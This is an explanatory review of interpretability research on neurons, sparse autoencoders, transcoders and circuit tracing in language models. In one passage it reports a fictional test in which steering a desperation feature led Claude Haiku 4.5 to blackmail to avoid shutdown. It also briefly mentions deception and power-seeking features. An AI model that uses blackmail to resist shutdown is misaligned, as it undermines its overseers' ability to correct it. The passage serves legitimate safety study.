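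The technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP sub-networks for each token. The paper set out three ways neurons could have turned out to be a bad unit of analysis. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might respond strongly to too many different things, or no description of their behaviour might be precise enough to predict it.

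In the first experiment, the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the mixture-of-experts blocks during each forward pass (each run of the model over a text). The language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The model can still fail badly on a particular task when average loss rises only slightly, because many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict.

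Tigges and colleagues next looked at what each neuron does inside circuits. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar patterns of connections into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

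Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model estimated the neuron's activation token by token from the description. Putting these estimates in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, in the range where the neuron is strongly active.
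- **Writing new text.** From the description, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests. Random text is rarely about sport, so even the vague description "sport" would score well for a neuron that responds only to basketball. The simulation result is more informative because it depends on the timing and strength of the activation, and it measures the effect on the model. Measuring that effect also improves on the 2023 method, which only compared estimated and real activations.

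In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025), Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce had already found that circuits built from MLP neurons could be about as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. On a subject-verb agreement task, around a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

### From 1.7% to 90%?

Set side by side, the old and new percentages suggest an enormous advance. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that they do not measure the same thing. The models differ, and so do the standards:

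| Model | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's baseline model before SoLU | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | An automated explanation passes the project's most generous measure | about 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% of neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job | about 90% of neuron poles |

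The second audit of GPT-2 XL, which Hindustan Times reports, is the most useful comparison because the model stayed the same. The rise from 1.7% to 70% must therefore come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both, rather than from newer or larger models. The figures do not show how much each contributed. A fairer comparison would apply the 2023 scoring method to the new explanations.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples of single-meaning neurons still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata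 included a percentage because early reviewers wanted one, but he considers it more important to know why things share a neuron.

Audits of strong activations would miss one possible form of superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over hundreds of neurons and each is only weakly active. The ablation result partly addresses this concern, since the model lost little on average without its weakest activations. Mixing like that in the pentagon, where two unrelated features share a pole at equal strength, should be visible in strong activations, but the audits rarely find it.

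Even if every neuron represented a single concept, the residual stream would still have superposition. An MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors those neurons add to the stream cannot all be at right angles to one another. Cammarata's claim is about the units that do the computing, and a researcher who reads a concept from the residual stream still has to deal with interference.

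### From readable parts to a whole model

Nanda's broader objection is that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Correct descriptions of both neurons would not reveal the plan. The indirect-object circuit had a milder version of this problem. Many of its attention heads had well-supported roles, but removing certain sets of heads exposed large gaps in the explanation.

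Cammarata argues that understanding accumulates because, as in a crossword, each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He also argues that larger models help because their neurons are more specialised. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he thinks some readers have taken his claims too far and considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

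The same summary quotes harsher critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That figure can be true even if 90% of neurons have a short description, because describing when a neuron fires leaves out most of how the network computes its output.

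Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it has not been peer reviewed. His employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the answer. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, partly to develop its core product. Some of the most enthusiastic responses came from OpenAI employees, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Goodfire was not always committed to neurons. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an interface built on the rival method, which the company retired in February 2026.

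## How do sparse autoencoders find features, and what have they found?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a trained language model. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. If neurons mix features because of superposition, these directions might be the features. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each direction represents. Many papers call every dictionary entry a feature from the outset, although some entries may not correspond to anything the language model uses.

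### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes how active each dictionary entry i is, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions in those amounts:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here h is the model's activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The vector e_i and the number b_i are the encoder's weights and bias for entry i, d_i is the entry's direction, scaled to length one, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

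L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. Because the dictionary has more directions than h has dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write h as a sum of them. The penalty favours sums with few active entries.

This example reuses the activation h = (5, 5, 2) and assumes an SAE has learned four directions. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and c is zero. The labels are invented.

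| Entry | Direction | Dot product with h | Bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark in Italy | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| English text | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Question | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Football | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 4.6 | −5 | 0 |

The football entry has a large dot product only because its direction overlaps with the first two, and its negative bias cancels this interference. The decoder then gives

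ĥ = 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (4.2, 5.6, 2)

so h equals two active features plus an error of (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose squared length is 1.

That error is exactly the "question" direction. Activating "question" as a third entry at strength 1 would make the reconstruction perfect but raise the total activation from 9 to 10. With λ = 0.5, this lowers the loss from 5.5 to 5. With λ = 2, it raises the loss from 19 to 20, so the entry is better left inactive. A higher λ therefore gives shorter lists, which are easier to read but leave more out.

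The L1 penalty also makes every activation weaker than it should be. With λ = 2, reducing the two activations from 7 and 2 to 6 and 1 increases the squared error from 1 to 3 but cuts the penalty from 18 to 14, so the total falls from 19 to 17.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI avoided this with a variant called TopK. It keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. Researchers choose the number of active entries directly, but that number is the same for every token, however simple or complicated the text is.

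Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each entry its own threshold. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give its basic loss as

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active entries)

In the example, a threshold of 5 for football and 1.5 for the others could replace the biases without changing the 7 or the 2. The number of active entries changes in jumps, so training has to approximate the gradient. For their own dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the number of active entries and a target.

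### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to two small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023). They scored descriptions of the SAE entries with OpenAI's automated method for neurons. The entries scored better than single residual-stream dimensions, random directions and directions from two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. On the indirect-object task, the researchers had to patch fewer SAE entries than principal components to move the model's output towards its output for a prompt with a different name.

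*Towards Monosemanticity* followed a month later and tested individual entries much more closely. The best example is an entry for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active, and 98% when the activation was strong. Ablating the entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers then trained a second model from a different random starting point, and its dictionary had an entry whose activations correlated with the original entry's at 0.91. But they had picked entries that were easy to test. They preferred a simple SAE to more powerful algorithms partly because those might recover information that the model cannot access.

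It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. Randomly chosen entries were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons, and for 82% of the entries they checked, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation with the entry above 0.3. The interpretability comparison used the neuron descriptions available in 2024, so it doesn't show how SAEs compare with the more carefully described neurons of 2026.

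Weeks later, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope in 2024, which gave researchers who could not afford such training more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind (2025) released its successor, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which reproduce what an MLP layer computes.

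| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | Twice the width of the residual stream in the main comparison | Automated descriptions, patching |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 | Specificity, ablation, match with a second model |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Specificity, languages and images, steering |
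| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | Effect of the reconstruction on predictions, recovery of known concepts |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | About 16,000 to 1 million | Reconstruction, effect on predictions, automated descriptions |

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known entry, from the largest Claude dictionary, is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" because nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. A few top examples can mislead, so Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fit the text at about 1,000 activations, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text the label describes exactly. The strong activations all matched the label well. Some weaker ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, perhaps because the entry represents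 related ideas to a lesser degree, or because of interference.

The entry also responded to the bridge in languages other than English. The researchers ran the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through Claude in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each example, this entry had the highest average activation of any entry. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

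Finally, the researchers held the entry at ten times its highest observed activation while Claude answered ordinary questions, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This is separate evidence for the label, because the label came from texts that activated the entry, while the steering used questions that did not. However, the activation was far beyond the entry's normal range. The researchers also had no good way to measure sensitivity, or how reliably the entry responds when the bridge comes up, and the Wikipedia test was only a basic check.

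Some features were more abstract. One responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same typo in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. When the researchers strengthened it on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Another feature represented addition. Strengthening it made Claude claim that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3.

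Other features concerned deception, power-seeking, dangerous weapons or the model itself. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from the existence of these features, since a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar.

### Splitting and absorption

Besides adding concepts, a larger dictionary can split an entry from a smaller one into several more specific entries, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, an entry for San Francisco in the 1-million dictionary corresponds to two entries in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. This makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because the answer depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

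Even in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could list them all. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working entries before a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens got its own. The reconstruction can still preserve a concept that has no entry, because several broader entries can combine to identify it, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" do for New York City.

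Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with S and another, at right angles, for the word "short", and that both have strength one when the model reads "short". An SAE can represent them with two entries, for a total activation of 2, or merge them into a single entry for "short" with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both options reconstruct the input perfectly, but training penalizes total activation, so it favors the merged entry. The entry for words that start with S then responds to "sharp" and "slow" but not to "short", and anyone who uses it to detect such words will miss "short" without knowing why.

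The Arabic entry in the one-layer model had a gap that looks similar. It was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic entry was active in exactly those places.

Google DeepMind chose Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, as a remedy. It requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, then a larger part that contains the first, and so on. A small inner dictionary has no room for a separate "short" entry, so its general S entry has to cover that word too. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* refers to earlier evidence that this reduces absorption, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page claims it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. It is less clear whether it also solves splitting, which McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem.

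### Dead entries and missing information

Many entries stop activating during training. Templeton and colleagues counted an entry as dead if it was never active in 10 million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of the smallest Claude dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working entries. *Towards Monosemanticity* had dealt with the problem by periodically resetting dead entries to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

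Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries were dead when they took no precautions. To reduce this, they started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead entries to predict what the working ones leave out. In their GPT-4 dictionary, only 7% of entries were dead.

Reconstruction error has been harder to fix. The Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. To test how much such errors affect predictions, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares using the reconstruction with setting the whole residual stream to zero. That score looks far better because zeroing the residual stream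 damages predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Some error may remain however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues' results fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero, which could mean that activations contain noise or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. McDougall and colleagues also tried to address the error by fine-tuning some of their SAEs, after normal training, to preserve the model's output probabilities as well as its activations. This should favour information that the model uses, though it doesn't ensure that each entry has a clear meaning.

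### Would another run find the same features?

An SAE starts training with random weights, and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. The close match for the Arabic entry was encouraging, but it was one well-chosen example.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared whole dictionaries across seeds. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of entries were stable when the SAE allowed 64 active entries per token, 56% when it allowed 128, and almost none when it allowed 256. More training generally increased stability at the two lower settings. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which tested several models, layers and dictionary sizes, found that a sizeable minority of features remained unstable no matter how long training lasted.

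An unstable entry can still be meaningful, because two runs may divide the same group of related concepts in different ways, as dictionaries of different sizes do. But researchers need further evidence before treating an entry from a single run as one of the model's basic parts.

Researchers can find stable entries by training several SAEs and keeping the entries that recur, but this multiplies the computation needed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* presents a method that needs only one training run. Six statistics from that run, including how closely other entries crowd around a given entry, predicted stability with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. How often an entry was active predicted it with a score of only 0.61. Gemma Scope 2 includes a few dictionaries trained from several seeds, so other researchers can compare entries across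 runs.

The set of entries active at one time can also be unstable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports this in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. One experiment tests whether entries become inactive when an adjective modifies a noun. If some of the entries for "car" become inactive in "red car", a researcher can't assume that a more specific phrase keeps the features of the general one. The experiment covers only adjectives, so paraphrases may behave differently.

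Another control is to train SAEs on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that these SAEs can still produce entries with plausible explanations. Even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, and text has plenty of structure. A convincing description may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model learned, so any claim based on automated descriptions alone needs this control. Stability across seeds was much better at distinguishing trained models from the random one. A large share of entries was stable in trained models, but that share collapsed in the random model.

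### Which features steer the model?

A feature can be real, stable and active without affecting the answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and ablated the active features one at a time. The two that contributed most to the answer "sad" represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Some of the most active features just represented words such as "alone" or "be" and were less useful for explaining the answer.

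The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a more awkward case, with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. When the prompt asked for the colour of grass, two active features responded to the word "green" and raised the probability of green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature feeds later features that handle colour codes in programming. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

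They then tested whether a model, Claude Opus 4.7, could pick out the feature that steers the output in each of ten groups of similar candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, which researchers usually use to label features. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. The texts that activate a feature most strongly are evidently a poor guide to its effect on the output, and the added information helped only somewhat. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small test.

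The same problem affects safety work. In a fictional scenario where an AI system could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, the researchers strengthened several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one led the model to blackmail, and it was also the only one connected to features for acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

Researchers have to find candidate features before they can test them, and a long conversation can produce millions of feature activations, many about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes an SAE trained on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. In one example, a model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature represented incorrect answers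 to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the turn-level features as a description of the turn in 77% of cases. But when it used features to identify one turn out of ten, it was right 74% of the time with turn-level features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often preserve the exact words.

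## How is a circuit traced from feature to feature?

An SAE lists the features that are active at one point in a model. Tracing a circuit also requires knowing which earlier features made a later one active, and by how much. These effects run through the attention and MLP blocks in between, and an SAE does not describe what those blocks compute.

MLPs make circuits especially hard to trace. A typical SAE feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so one feature's effect on another depends on what else is active. Suppose a researcher patches a feature for Polish surnames and finds that it helps to activate a later feature. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that this establishes little, because English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, and in another text the Polish feature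 might have no effect on it.

### Estimating connections with gradients

One option is to accept this limit and measure the connections only on chosen prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues did this with Pythia-70M, a small open model, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. They kept each SAE's reconstruction error, ε, as its own node in the graph, so nothing in the real activation is lost.

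To study how the model matches verbs to subjects, they used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured m = log P("are") − log P("is"). Patching each feature separately would take one run per feature, so they estimated the effect of changing a node a from its value on one prompt to its value on the other:

effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient is the rate at which m changes as a changes. If the gradient is 0.5 and the feature goes from 0 to 3, the estimated change in m is 1.5. A single backward pass, which works back from the output, gives the gradients for all the nodes. This straight-line estimate was poor for some early layers, so Marks and colleagues used gradients from ten points between the two values.

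Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison favors the features, because each ε node counts as one node but holds a whole vector of activation that the features don't explain. The circuits performed much worse without the ε nodes in the residual stream.

The circuits were still useful for reducing a classifier's reliance on gender. The researchers trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They examined the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and ablated them. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

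### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues instead replaced the MLP with something easier to follow. An SAE takes an activation and reproduces that same activation, but a transcoder takes an MLP's input x and reproduces the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The loss has the same two terms as a basic SAE's, but the error is the difference between TC(x) and the MLP's real output.

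Each feature i has an encoder vector e_i, which reads from the residual stream before the MLP, and a decoder vector d_i, which writes to it afterwards. The nonlinear step is inside the feature. Once a feature has written its output, a later feature at the same token can read it straight from the residual stream, where there is only addition. The direct contribution of feature i to the input of a later feature j is therefore

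z_i (d_i · e_j)

Only the first factor depends on the text. A researcher can look for features with a large d_i · e_j to find out whether English surnames could also activate the later feature. Replacing d_i with token embeddings shows which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk".

As a test, the researchers tried to work out what some features represent without reading the texts that activate them. One feature in GPT-2 small received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the texts.

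Transcoders seemed no harder to interpret than SAEs. In a blind rating, 41 of 50 transcoder features had a clear pattern, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. With the same number of active features, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders.

Attention heads also carry information between features. With the attention weights on a prompt held constant, a head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds the results. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses this to build a graph of transcoder features and heads that is exactly linear for that prompt, with no gradient approximation.

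### Building a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They also studied a small research model with 18 layers. Their main change was the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

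ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

where a(k) holds the activations of the features in layer k. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training reduces the reconstruction error at all layers together, along with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

A cross-layer transcoder is useful because models often repeat a concept layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. The average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. If the model really does this, the cross-layer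 graph describes it incorrectly.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction gives a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model (10 million features), the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so this figure excludes the easiest predictions. Still, a model that matches the original only half the time is a poor substitute for it, and errors in early layers can compound in later ones.

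### Making it match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the denominators that layer normalisation uses to rescale the residual stream.
2. They hold these values fixed in the replacement.
3. At each layer and token position, they add a constant error term, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

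The local replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original. This is not evidence that it works in the same way, because the error terms would guarantee a match even if the transcoder had learned nothing. The replacement is simpler, however, because its only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active.

### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: active features, token embeddings, error terms and likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

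A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source, and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e(t)

The sum runs over the layers ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads. The vector d(s, ℓ) is the source's decoder for layer ℓ, and e(t) is the target's encoder. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how a change at one place in the residual stream affects another. It includes only the paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Effects that pass through another feature appear as separate edges.

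In this example with invented numbers, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the target feature, at "in", promotes "Rome". Its encoder vector is (1, 0.5, 0). Three earlier features contribute to it, and each writes to one layer.

The first is at "Colosseum", so an attention head has to carry its output to "in". Suppose the head gives that position half of its attention and copies the vector unchanged. J then just multiplies by 0.5. With a decoder of (1, 0.4, 0), the connection is

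w = 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0) = 0.6

The other two features are already at "in" and reach the target through the residual stream, so J leaves their output as it is.

| Source feature | Decoder | Factor from J | w | Activation a | Edge A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | (1, 0.4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Place name expected | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Ruined building | (−0.5, 0.4, 0) | 1 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.6 |

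The edges add up to the target's input, 2.4 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 3. If its threshold is 1, the target is active with strength 3. Without the Colosseum feature, the input would be 0.6, too low to activate the target. The negative edge might reflect a competing continuation, "in ruins". In a real graph, token embeddings and error terms also contribute to the sum. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a circuit cannot be traced back past them.

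### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and divide each edge by the total going into its target, which turns it into a share. If 50% of the input to an output token comes from feature X and 40% of the input to X comes from feature Y, then Y influences the output through X with a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For a matrix A of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

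B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then remove weak edges among them. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts, but only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so the researchers merge them into one "supernode". The simplified graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for its first letter, and from there to "DAG".

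Grouping also helps with feature splitting. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. But they group features by hand, using their judgement, because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. They can also mislabel features. Even in simple addition, they sometimes thought a feature represented a sum ending in 5 when it represented numbers ending in 6 and 9.

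### Testing a graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. For the acronym, they set every feature in a group to the negative of its normal activation. Doing this to the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, as the graph predicted. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA".

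The tests keep attention weights fixed, as the graph does, so they are nearly certain to confirm a direct edge from feature A to feature B. Testing a chain is more informative, because the graph then predicts that suppressing A will weaken B, then C, and finally the output.

The researchers ablated every feature in the graph across 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions.

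The case studies used tests that were fairly easy to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, sometimes by large amounts, and chose the range of layers where the change had the most effect. The results are therefore better evidence for a graph's broad outline than for its exact numbers.

### What the graphs leave out

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than error nodes. For a sentence from a patent document, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. Even in the cross-layer graph, about 39% of the influence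 on the output started at an error node.

On unusual text, the errors can hide all the steps researchers want to trace. Haiku refused a misspelled, erratically capitalized request for malware, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's absence can explain an answer. For example, a model may answer a question because something suppressed the features that would have made it decline. To find such features, the researchers compare pairs of prompts and look for features active in only one.

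A graph for one prompt may not apply to another, and a general wiring diagram has proved difficult to read. The product of decoder and encoder gives a fixed weight between any two features, but many of the largest weights connect features that never appear together. These weights are interference of the kind in the pentagon example, and they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying the weight between features i and j by a measure of how often and how strongly they are active together:

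E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where E is the average over a large body of text. More of the top connections then make sense. But this correction can erase a real connection if one feature consistently prevents the other from activating.

### Why did the head look there?

Freezing attention leaves the largest gap. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku produces "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but does not explain why a head attended to that word rather than another, which is the main thing an induction head has to compute. Similarly, when Haiku chooses option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that it copied the letter B but not how it identified the right answer.

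Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central. They found many other prompts for which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) identifies the same weakness in earlier work on feature circuits, including the methods of Marks and Dunefsky.

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a remedy. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the attention score that W_QK gives to two positions is a sum over pairs of features:

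score = Σ_i Σ_k a_i a_k (v_iᵀ W_QK v_k) + terms for biases and errors

Here i indexes the features at the position the head attends from, k indexes those at the position it attends to, and v is a feature's direction. Listing the largest terms shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. A second calculation splits each edge in the graph by attention head, showing researchers which heads to examine.

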